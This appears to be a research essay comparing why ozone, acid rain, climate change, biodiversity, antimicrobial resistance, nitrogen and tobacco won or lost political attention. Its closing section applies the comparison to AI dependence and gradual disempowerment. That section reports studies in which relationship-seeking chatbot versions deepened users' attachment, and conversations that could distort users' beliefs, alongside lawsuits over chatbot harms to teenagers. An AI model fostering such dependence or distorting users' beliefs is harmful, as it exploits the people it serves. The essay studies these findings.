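For laws and treaties, the main rival explanation is cost. Governments may have acted on ozone and acid rain because the remedies were cheap, and done less about climate change because its remedies were expensive.

| | Ozone depletion | Acid rain in the US | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Five companies dominated CFC production | Power stations, at first the dirtiest 110 | Almost every industry in every country |
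| Substitutes | Available at once for spray cans, later for other uses | Low-sulphur coal, or equipment to clean chimney gases | Few cheap ones in the 1990s, many more now |
| Expected cost to the US | $21 billion in total | Up to $5 billion a year, according to critics | About $325 billion in total for the Kyoto Protocol |
| Who gained? | Americans at risk of skin cancer, and makers of substitutes | North-eastern states, Canada and producers of low-sulphur coal | Mostly future generations and poorer countries |

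*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares what American officials and economists expected from the two treaties. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits, about 170 times the expected cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. Even if no other country had cut its emissions, the estimated benefits would have been 65 times the cost. A similar analysis by the president's economic advisers helped settle a 1987 dispute within the Reagan administration over how strict the controls should be.

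By contrast, influential analyses expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost the United States far more than the country would gain. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the most likely cost at $325 billion, with a range of $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits.

The best evidence for Sunstein's argument is that governments changed sides between ozone and climate change. Britain, home of the large CFC producer ICI, resisted strict ozone controls that the United States wanted, and later supported climate targets that the United States rejected. Costs can explain both positions, while a general commitment to the environment cannot. Several European targets at Kyoto were easier to meet than they looked. By 1997 Germany's emissions were already 10 per cent below their 1990 level, because industry in the former East Germany had collapsed,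 and Britain's were 5 per cent below.

The rich countries that expected to benefit from ozone protection could also pay poorer ones to take part. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop. Hope's *Why we may never get a Montreal protocol for climate change* (2014) adds that the United States was powerful enough in 1987 to push other governments towards an agreement, whereas at least four major powers now disagree about climate policy.

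Critics accept the contrast but doubt that national totals explain political decisions. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein in 2008, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. The ozone figures, for example, depend heavily on the value economists give to deaths avoided more than a century later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a legal blog post, argues that total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what governments do. An industry facing large losses will lobby harder than millions of people who each gain a little. On ozone, the leading American company eventually wanted the treaty too, so it is hard to tell whether national totals or industry lobbying explains the decision.

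### DuPont's change of position

That company was DuPont. After Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". The company reduced its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, but still maintained that CFCs posed no immediate danger.

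Sunstein says the reasons are unclear but suggests several. CFCs were not especially profitable, and opposing controls could damage DuPont's reputation. American producers had made progress on substitutes and could expect to sell them abroad if a treaty restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont warned that an agreement needed to cover as many countries as possible, or production would move to those outside it.

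DuPont already had commercial reasons to prepare for a world without CFCs, but a scientific assessment seems to have determined when it gave them up. In early March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was declining over much of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company's costs had hardly changed in the three weeks between the two statements.

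### Forecast and actual prices for sulphur permits

Expected and actual costs can be compared for acid rain, because power stations traded their sulphur permits, called allowances, at a public price. The first phase covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, at 110 power plants, according to *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (Stavins, 2005). According to the Cato Institute, critics warned that cutting emissions would cost hundreds of dollars a ton. At the first official auction, in 1993, permits for use from 1995, when the first phase began, sold for as little as $131 a ton. By 1996 the auction price had fallen to about $66.

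Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute much of the saving to earlier deregulation of the railways, which was unrelated to acid rain but made it cheaper to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to Midwestern power stations. Some companies had also installed cleaning equipment because they expected high permit prices. They could not undo the investment when prices fell, so they needed fewer permits and added to the surplus. Permit prices rose above $1,000 in 2005, when companies expected stricter rules.

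Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, call the programme a great success by almost every measure. Low permit prices help explain why the programme met so little resistance after Congress passed the 1990 law, but they cannot explain the vote itself, which took place before anyone had seen the prices.

### What is left for the carriers to explain?

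Cost explains the difference between the ozone and climate treaties better than any carrier does. Climate change had a longer measurement record, larger assessments and bigger conferences, but it still got weaker rules. More of the same carriers would probably not have made those rules as strong as the ozone rules.

Cost is less useful for explaining when governments acted. The same few companies dominated CFC production in 1982, when international talks were making little progress, and in 1987, when the talks succeeded. American power stations could already burn low-sulphur coal or clean their chimney gases in 1982, eight years before Congress required large cuts in sulphur emissions. Measurements, campaigners and elections fit those dates better.

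Carriers also influenced the costs and benefits. Public concern about spray cans helped bring about the American ban of 1978, which gave producers a reason to develop substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. The huge estimates of the Montreal Protocol's benefits depended on scientists linking CFCs to ozone loss and ozone loss to skin cancer. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a clear solution, and climate change a "wicked" one that governments can only manage. The distinction is useful, but ozone looked much less tame in 1974, when industry disputed the science and had no replacement for many uses of CFCs.

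An easy remedy is an especially poor explanation for lasting attention, because it tends to end it. Acid rain faded from American news once the permit system was working, while climate change has stayed on the agenda partly because it is so expensive to solve. A problem that is expensive to solve needs carriers for longer, to keep some governments working on it until better remedies exist. Germany began paying generous guaranteed prices for solar power in 2000, when its newspapers still gave climate change very little space. The market this created helped make solar panels cheap enough for countries with much weaker climate policies to buy.

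## Which slow problems had strong evidence and still lost attention?

Tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all won lasting attention, but the features they share might be just as common among problems that did not. Three other slow-moving problems allow a comparison: biodiversity loss, which is the decline in the variety of living things; antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which develops when microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them; and nitrogen pollution, which comes mainly from fertiliser and manure. Scientists have documented all three for decades. None has vanished from politics, but biodiversity gets far less coverage than climate change, interest in AMR has come in waves, and nitrogen rarely makes the news in most countries.

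| Carrier | Biodiversity loss | Antimicrobial resistance | Nitrogen pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured numbers | Living Planet Index, but hard to interpret | Several competing death estimates | Many local readings, no well-known global figure |
| Repeated assessments | Yes, from a body founded in 2012 | Single reviews; permanent panel launched in December 2026 | A European assessment in 2011, no permanent global body |
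| Shocks and symbols | Famous animals, few sudden events | Occasional "superbug" scares | Local fish kills and algal blooms |
| Campaign organisations | Many, some very large | Few, mostly professional bodies | Hardly any devoted to it |
| Expert networks | Strong | Strong | Strong but small |
| Scheduled meetings | Treaty conference, usually every two years | UN meetings in 2016 and 2024, no treaty | Covered in part by other treaties |

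### Biodiversity had nearly everything

Governments opened the biodiversity and climate conventions for signature at the same summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and for the rest of the decade newspapers gave the two subjects about equal space. In *Our House Is Burning* (2018), Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues counted articles in 12 American, Canadian and British newspapers from 1991 to 2016. Climate change began to get more coverage in 2000. It received 3.3 times as much as biodiversity over the whole period and up to eight times as much in 2016.

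Events explain the gap in coverage between climate change and biodiversity better than a shortage of research does. Legagneux and colleagues listed 66 events in advance and checked whether peaks in coverage coincided with them. Fourteen of the 17 climate peaks did, compared with five of the 15 biodiversity peaks. After 2006 the number of climate papers published each year grew about two and a half times as fast as the number on biodiversity, but the gap in coverage was much wider than that and had opened earlier.

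The eightfold figure probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers searched for terms such as "biodiversity" and "endangered species", and a story about disappearing bees may use neither. They also removed articles that matched both the climate and biodiversity searches, which would have excluded a larger share of the biodiversity articles. However, they tried other keywords and found much the same pattern. The ratio may have changed since, because climate coverage has fallen. MeCCO ranks 2025 tenth for climate coverage among the 22 years it has tracked.

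A newer study, *Media coverage of biodiversity falls short compared to climate change* (Mammides and Campos-Arceiz, 2025), still found a large gap in worldwide news coverage and internet searches between two UN conferences held in late 2022. The biodiversity conference in Montreal agreed a major new framework, including a target to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. It attracted significantly less attention than the climate conference a month earlier, even in countries with exceptionally rich wildlife. However, the study compared only one pair of meetings, and they differed in more than their subject. About a hundred national leaders went to the climate conference, while hardly any went to the Montreal meeting, which also overlapped with the football World Cup.

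One explanation for the gap is that governments founded biodiversity's assessment body, IPBES, in 2012, more than twenty years after its climate counterpart, the IPCC. Legagneux and colleagues point out that climate coverage took 10 to 15 years to rise after the IPCC's creation, and suggest that biodiversity coverage might follow. But their data show that the IPCC had existed for 12 years before climate coverage pulled ahead of biodiversity coverage, so an assessment body cannot have been enough by itself.

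Biodiversity's best-known number is also difficult to use. The Living Planet Index, from WWF and the Zoological Society of London, tracks thousands of populations of vertebrates. Its 2024 edition reported an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020, which many people took to mean that 73 per cent of wild animals had gone. The index averages proportional changes instead. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another grows from 100 to 190. The total is still 200, but the average change, in simplified form, is:

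√(0.1 × 1.9) ≈ 0.44

The index would therefore fall by 56 per cent. This is a reasonable way to detect the collapse of one population, but it takes a paragraph to explain, and no government can trace the number to its own actions as it can with tonnes of sulphur.

Appealing animals have not brought lasting attention to biodiversity loss. In 2021 scientists recognised Rice's whale, which lives in the Gulf of Mexico, as a separate species, with perhaps fifty left. *Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species* found that this did not set off an issue-attention cycle in the news, even though the whale seemed an ideal symbol. Climate change may also absorb some of the concern. *Free word association analysis of German laypeople's perception of biodiversity* found that Germans most often associated biodiversity loss with "species loss" and "climate change".

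Biodiversity therefore shows that the carriers are not enough to win high public attention. Part of the reason may be that its versions were weaker, with a late assessment body, a confusing index and a treaty that the United States never joined. But the climate treaty has also been weak for most of its life.

### Antimicrobial resistance: large numbers, small budgets

The first international report on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) appeared in 1955. *Waves of attention* (Overton, Fortané et al., 2021) collected 248 such reports published up to 2020 and found that interest rose and fell several times. Concern about antibiotics in animal feed faded in the 1980s. A second wave of interest in AMR began in the mid-1990s, and UN organisations tried to turn it into coordinated action with an announcement on 11 September 2001. Bioterrorism and pandemics then dominated the agenda.

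The third wave was the largest. In 2014 the British government commissioned a review from the economist Jim O'Neill, whose 2016 report estimated that antimicrobial resistance could kill up to 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world $100 trillion. It estimated that effective action would cost up to $40 billion over ten years. That September the UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on resistance. Governments promised to write national plans but set no target for reducing deaths.

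The number of international reports on antimicrobial resistance peaked in 2017 and was already declining before the COVID-19 pandemic. Overton and colleagues describe funding cuts by major donors, including Britain. In 2025 the British government said it would close the Fleming Fund, which had paid for laboratories to track resistance in poorer countries. These cuts suggest that organisations were doing less work on the problem, and not just moving from writing plans to carrying them out.

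The second UN meeting, in September 2024, was more specific. Governments promised to cut deaths associated with bacterial AMR by 10 per cent by 2030 and called for $100 million to help countries fund their plans, a small sum compared with O'Neill's estimate. But they dropped a draft target to reduce antimicrobial use in farming by 30 per cent.

Two years later, Fletcher (2026) reported in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that action lagged far behind these promises and that only about 10 per cent of national plans had adequate funding. Nearly every African Union country has a plan, but only a third of the plans have cost estimates, a budget and a way to monitor progress, according to allAfrica (2026). The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) told governments that acknowledging the threat was no longer enough, Adebowale-Tambe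 (2026) reports in *AMR*.

The 2024 declaration also asked for an independent evidence panel to start in 2025. Four international organisations launched it on 7 December 2026, at a ministerial conference in Abuja. It has no members yet. Thirty experts will be chosen through an open call, and they will serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretariat will be in Nairobi, and its hosts hope to hold a first plenary meeting in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

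An agreed number would be a useful early product. The most recent major study estimated that bacterial AMR was associated with 4.71 million deaths in 2021, of which 1.14 million were attributable to it. The first figure counts everyone who died of a resistant infection, while the second counts only those who would have lived if the drugs had still worked. Advocates often mix the two. FAO's *Get Involved 2026* (2026), the UN food agency's page for a yearly awareness week, gives more than 4.7 million deaths a year now and up to 39 million by 2050. The 39 million counts only attributable deaths, and the researchers expect the toll to rise. But 39 million over the 26 years from 2025 is 1.5 million a year, so a reader comparing the page's two figures could wrongly conclude that the toll is about to fall by two-thirds.

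The promised 10 per cent cut has a similar weakness. Its baseline is an earlier estimate of 4.95 million deaths in 2019. When governments made the promise, the 2021 estimate was already 5 per cent lower, probably because of revised methods and fewer other infections during the pandemic.

### Nitrogen: agreed science and almost no audience

Most of the air is nitrogen, but plants can use it only in reactive forms such as ammonia and nitrate. Factories have made these forms on a large scale since the early twentieth century, and the resulting fertiliser helps to feed about half the world's people. Crops take up roughly half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. The rest escapes, and the same atom can do several kinds of damage in turn. It may drift from a barn as ammonia, form harmful particles in the air, and then fall on a heath, where it favours grass over rarer plants. From there it may wash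 into a river, feed algae at sea, and finally return to the air as nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer.

In 2009 an influential group of scientists proposed safe limits for the planet and judged that people had already crossed three of them, for climate change, biodiversity loss and nitrogen. Two years later, the European Nitrogen Assessment estimated the damage from nitrogen pollution in the European Union at between €70 billion and €320 billion a year. Neither finding made nitrogen a familiar public issue. Its effects appear in the news under other names, such as smog, algal blooms or unsafe drinking water, and different ministries deal with each.

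In 2019 a group of governments meeting in Sri Lanka set an ambition to halve nitrogen waste by 2030. In its 2022 resolution on the subject, the UN Environment Assembly called only for a significant reduction.

Nitrogen pollution has occasionally become a major national issue. In October 1986 Danish television showed dead lobsters from waters that had lost their oxygen, and the next year parliament adopted a plan to halve nitrogen losses. Researchers and a large conservation society had already been warning about farm pollution, so the footage, much like the ozone map, drew attention to a known problem.

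In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court struck down the permit system for activities that release nitrogen near protected nature areas in 2019. The ruling held up thousands of building projects, and the government proposed large cuts in livestock. Farmers blocked motorways with tractors, and a new party that took up their cause won the most seats in the 2023 provincial elections. Nitrogen suddenly became one of the best-known issues in Dutch politics, but much of the attention went to farmers who might lose their livelihoods.

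### Why some health problems win priority

Research on global health offers a more systematic way to compare neglected problems. Shiffman and Smith (2007), in *Generation of Political Priority for Global Health Initiatives*, define political priority as sustained concern among leaders, backed by policies and by resources in proportion to the harm. They list 11 factors that make it more likely, in four groups:

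- **Actors:** a united expert community, respected leaders, strong coordinating institutions and pressure from grassroots groups.
- **Ideas:** a description of the problem that the experts agree on, and one that persuades outsiders, above all politicians.
- **Context:** policy windows, and effective international rules and institutions in the field.
- **Issue characteristics:** credible indicators, severe harm and simple, affordable remedies.

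They applied the list to deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, using 23 interviews and more than seventy documents. UN agencies and the World Bank launched the Safe Motherhood Initiative in 1987, when about half a million women were dying each year, and aimed to halve that number by 2000. Twenty years after the launch, nearly everyone interviewed was disappointed with the political support the initiative had won.

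Experts were divided over whether to concentrate on emergency care or on trained attendants at every birth, and no UN agency took the lead. The organisers had chosen the name "safe motherhood" partly because the Reagan administration could not object to it, but it put off many feminists, who might have been strong allies. Maternal deaths are also hard to measure, because they are so rare in any one district that most surveys cannot detect a change in the rate.

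Shiffman and Smith warn that probably no factor is necessary or sufficient. HIV/AIDS attracted a lot of money even though its experts disagreed with each other, and so did polio even though it affected few people. Shiffman and Smith also could not say how much each factor mattered, and with 11 unweighted factors one can explain almost any outcome after the fact.

About four million newborns and roughly 529,000 mothers were dying each year, and cheap ways to save the newborns existed. Even so, maternal survival became a global priority two decades before newborn survival, according to *Setting the global health agenda* (Smith and Shiffman, 2016). Evidently, neither the number of deaths nor the cost of preventing them determined which problem became a priority first. Shiffman's later work gave more weight to how advocates describe a problem, according to *The Magic Pudding*, a commentary on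 it.

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) scores high on severity but low on most of the other criteria. Four organisations share responsibility for it, and few patients campaign about it. People calling for action often described it as a threat to rich countries from poor ones. In 2008 researchers named a resistance enzyme after New Delhi, and Indian politicians complained that the name stigmatised their country. *An Awkward Fit* (Kirchhelle and Podolsky, 2022) argues that international health rules suit AMR poorly because they were developed around the rapid control of single pathogens, whereas resistance occurs in a vast range of microbes and environments.

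### What was missing?

These problems may differ from tobacco, ozone and climate change in whether they have a single cause, an agreed number, identifiable victims, a clear opponent or an affordable remedy.

Having a single main cause does not seem to be enough to hold public attention. Most nitrogen pollution comes from farming, yet it has less public presence than biodiversity loss or antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which both have many causes. The cost of the remedy does not explain much either. Controlling AMR would be a bargain on O'Neill's figures, yet it lost attention, while climate change stayed on the agenda with a far more expensive remedy.

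The lack of visible victims and a memorable number matters more in explaining why antimicrobial resistance lost attention. A cancer patient who dies of a resistant infection is usually recorded as a cancer death, and the family may never hear the word "resistance". Smoking deaths had the same problem until health officials settled on a national total. Climate campaigners have the 1.5-degree target, but biodiversity had no number as memorable until the 30 per cent target of 2022, which measures protected area rather than species survival.

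The lack of a clear opponent may be the most important difference. Cigarette makers, chemical companies, power companies and oil companies all fought regulation in public. Legagneux and colleagues note that disputes with climate sceptics helped keep climate change in the news, although they also confused readers. Antibiotic resistance has no clear opponent, and the people who overuse antibiotics include doctors, farmers and worried parents. Nitrogen became a leading issue in the Netherlands once farmers were fighting the government over it. However, opponents usually organise after regulation becomes likely, so conflict may partly result from attention. Seven problems are also too few to separate the effects of five features.

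### Attention from experts alone

Specialists might reply that these problems did not need the public. British sales of antibiotics for farm animals fell by 59 per cent between 2014 and 2022, mainly because vets, farmers and regulators agreed on targets for each type of livestock. Denmark had roughly halved the nitrogen leaching from its fields by the early 2000s, long after the news had stopped covering the lobsters. About a sixth of the world's land now has some official protection. In each case specialists kept working on the problem, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

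Policies that a few organisations can carry out can succeed without much public attention. European emissions of nitrogen oxides, which come largely from vehicles and power stations, have more than halved since 1990 under rules that few voters could name. Ammonia emissions have fallen much less, although the same experts and air pollution convention cover them. Regulators could set standards for carmakers and power companies, but ammonia comes from millions of farms, and governments have been reluctant to confront farmers.

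## What does tobacco teach about harms people choose and enjoy?

Unlike ozone depletion, smoking is a harm people choose, and many enjoy it. The tobacco industry relied on this for decades. *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that in public relations, companies used "freedom of choice" to mean a right to smoke, while in court they used it to mean that smokers had only themselves to blame for their illnesses.

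This argument is especially effective against action on a slow-moving problem, because it lets a government treat hundreds of thousands of deaths a year as the result of private decisions it can leave alone. AI poses a similar problem, since people would lose influence partly by using something they find helpful. Anti-smoking campaigners answered the argument in four ways, and each led to different rules.

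### Addiction undermines choice

Tobacco lawyers saw early that addiction threatened the industry's defence of smoking. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine". In the same memo, which appears in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, he proposed a voluntary warning on packs to strengthen the companies' usual defence that smokers had accepted the risk. Addiction weakens that defence, because knowing the risk does little to help someone who cannot stop. In 1980 a Tobacco Institute employee passed on a reminder from the industry's law firm that nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted, according to SourceWatch's *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue*.

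Surgeon General C. Everett Koop made the argument official in *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1988). The 1964 committee had called tobacco "habituating", a category in which experts then also put cocaine. The opening chapter of Koop's report, *Introduction, Overview, Summary, and Conclusions*, instead set three main tests of drug dependence, all of which nicotine met: people use the drug compulsively, often despite wanting to stop; it alters mood by acting on the brain; and its effects are rewarding enough to make people take more.

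Millions of smokers have quit without help, which is an obvious objection to calling smoking addictive. Koop replied that about 30 per cent of narcotics users who go beyond occasional use also stop by themselves, and that nobody concludes narcotics are not addictive. His reply is good, but it also means that addiction weakens choice but does not remove it.

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 by five votes to four. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, the majority reasoned that the law would then have required the FDA to ban such a dangerous product, which Congress had never intended. Congress gave the FDA the authority in its 2009 tobacco law.

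### Second-hand smoke harms others

The second answer concerned harm to nonsmokers, so it did not depend on how much control smokers had. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on 91,540 non-smoking wives aged 40 and over in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*. Interviewers had asked husbands and wives separately about their habits. Over 14 years, 174 of the women died of lung cancer.

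| Husband's smoking | Wives' lung cancer deaths | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more cigarettes a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

A wife's risk of lung cancer rose with the amount her husband smoked, as one would expect if smoke were the cause. His drinking had no clear effect on that risk, and his smoking had no clear effect on her risk of stomach cancer, so a generally unhealthy household is an unlikely explanation. The extra risk to any one woman was small, about nine deaths a year per 100,000 wives of the heaviest smokers. A 1997 review of 37 studies by Allan Hackshaw and colleagues found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 24 per cent on average. That increase is tiny compared with the one from smoking itself, but it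 mattered politically because the victims had not chosen it.

Ong and Glantz report in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that the tobacco industry attacked Hirayama's study in advertisements that reached an estimated 80 per cent of Americans, although its own scientists had concluded that the study was correct. The campaign backfired because other epidemiologists wanted to know who was right, and by 1986 the Surgeon General had 13 studies to draw on. Glantz was a prominent opponent of the industry, but the company memos that he and Ong quote are explicit.

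Cities, states and countries then banned smoking in offices, restaurants and other indoor places, as England did in 2007. Smokers could still smoke elsewhere, so these rules were easier to defend than a ban on cigarettes would have been. The rules also made it easier to quit.

### Most smokers start young

The argument that adults have a right to choose to smoke is weaker if they started at 15. The Surgeon General's 1994 report found that nearly all first use of tobacco happens before the end of high school, and that most adolescent smokers are addicted and have tried to quit, according to CDC's *Publication of Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health*. The FDA called smoking "a pediatric disease" when it issued its 1996 rules, which mainly restricted sales and advertising to minors. The rules lapsed with the Supreme Court decision and returned in 2010. In 2019 Congress raised the minimum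 age for buying tobacco to 21.

Britain has gone further with the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which Parliament passed in spring 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old that person becomes, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026). The oldest people affected turn 18 on the day the ban begins, so no adult loses an existing right to buy. Smoking remains legal, and the offences apply only to sellers and to adults who buy for someone under the ban. When the department published its guidance in August, Parliament had not yet debated the detailed rules on checking ages in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

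People born in 2009 will still be able to buy vapes at 18, so legislators evidently objected more to deaths from smoking than to nicotine dependence.

The British charity ASH (not John Banzhaf's American group of the same name) cites projections in *New year, new smokefree future* that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2 per cent in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. In the same modelling, the law prevents 154,800 deaths by 2100. Both projections depend on later governments keeping the law. New Zealand passed a law with the same birth-date cutoff in 2022, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before the sales ban had started.

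The tobacco industry calls such laws prohibition. New Zealand researchers reply, in *Looking back and planning ahead*, that addiction removes choice. That argument fits a long-term smoker better than a 40-year-old who has never smoked and wants to try a cigar. A better defence of the British law is that hardly anyone starts smoking at 40.

### The companies knew

In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Soon afterwards Stanton Glantz received a box of Brown & Williamson papers from an anonymous sender. Merrell Williams, who had worked for one of the company's law firms, had stolen them. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) covers company papers from 1962 to 1984, in which employees consistently treated nicotine as the reason people used tobacco. Customers could hardly have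 made an informed choice while the company hid what it knew about nicotine.

The states also got around the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke by suing to recover what the states themselves had spent on treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. The other four, Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas, had already settled separately.

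The companies agreed to pay more than $204 billion by 2025 and to continue paying indefinitely, according to *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They gave up billboards, cartoon characters and marketing aimed at minors, paid $1.45 billion for public education, and had to open their files to the public. They also had to dissolve three trade groups, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. Cigarettes stayed on sale, and the states have spent only a small part of the money on preventing smoking.

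In 2000, Philip Morris became the first major tobacco company to admit that nicotine is addictive (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018, *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*). In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for fifty years and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). She ordered them to publish corrections.

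### Do people become dependent on AI?

The 1988 report defined drug dependence as involving a drug that enters the bloodstream, which chatbots do not supply. But psychiatrists have since recognised gambling and video gaming as possible addictions, so the lack of a drug does not rule out addiction to chatbots.

The evidence on emotional reliance is mixed. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or by one of two voices, on personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. Neither the format nor the subject significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, but lonely people may talk to it more. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

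Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues found stronger signs of dependence in randomised trials with 3,532 people. They varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less enjoyable, yet users grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Researchers associate addiction with wanting something more while liking it less. The month of use had no detectable benefit for users' psychological or social health.

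Severe attachment seems rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that share was about 1.2 million people.

The evidence for loss of skill is somewhat better. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before and some after the doctors had begun using AI in other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before to 22.4 per cent after. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Doctors do find more adenomas while they are using AI. In a 2023 review of 21 randomised trials, Cesare Hassan and colleagues reported detection rates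 of 44.0 per cent with AI and 35.9 per cent without it.

Two experiments tested how AI assistance affects learning. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not significantly lower exam results. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research at Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for the rest, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Participants who asked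 the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

These experiments suggest that how people use AI matters at least as much as how often they use it. That is a major difference from smoking, where every extra cigarette adds risk.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more highly than others, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to the harm.

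### Lawsuits and school bans

American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so lawyers have sued social media companies over design features such as endless scrolling and automatic video play. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had started using their services as a child. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. As in the tobacco cases, lawyers relied heavily on internal documents. Both companies said they would appeal.

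Chatbot companies face similar claims. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let the case proceed in May 2025 and treated the app as a product whose design could be defective. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Character.AI and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

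The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company denied responsibility and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Cigarette companies made a similar argument in court when they appealed to free choice, although most of the plaintiffs they faced were adults.

Schools have acted without waiting for the courts. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all students. The argument about starting young applies to AI better than the other three do, because children are still learning the skills that adults might lose. But Bastani's results suggest that a blanket ban also excludes tools that help students practise without doing the work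 for them. A school ban is much narrower than the British tobacco law, since companies can still offer chatbots to the same children at home.

### Does lost influence resemble second-hand smoke?

If AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, people who never use it would lose bargaining power along with everyone else. Gradual disempowerment resembles second-hand smoke in that it would also harm people who didn't choose it, so users couldn't defend their use as a purely personal choice.

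The similarity is limited because second-hand smoke harms people close to the smoker. Hirayama could link each woman to one husband, and a husband who quit would have lowered his wife's exposure. One person who gives up AI has no noticeable effect on anyone's influence. A smoking ban can also protect non-smokers by sending smokers outside, but people can't be separated from the economy or the state in the same way.

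Suppose a million people each gain $100 a year from handing a task to AI, and each person's use reduces the value of everyone's influence by $0.0002. One user then costs the whole population:

$0.0002 × 1,000,000 = $200

The user bears almost none of this, so using AI is the sensible choice. If all million people use it, each gains $100 and loses $200. Anyone who abstains gives up the $100 and still loses nearly $200. The example shows how reasonable choices can leave everybody worse off, though nobody can price influence this way and the real effect may be smaller or larger.

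Antibiotics are a closer comparison to gradual AI disempowerment than cigarettes are. Each prescription may help the patient while adding slightly to resistance that affects everyone. Doctors therefore try to prevent wasteful use rather than ask patients to give up antibiotics altogether. But antibiotic resistance has held attention poorly, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to keep gradual disempowerment on the agenda.

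Researchers also have no measure of harm from AI comparable to Hirayama's table. They cannot say how much influence people lose for a given amount of AI use, and they have not established a relation between hours of use and deaths. A campaign that promised such figures would be easy to discredit.

### The case against treating AI use as a vice

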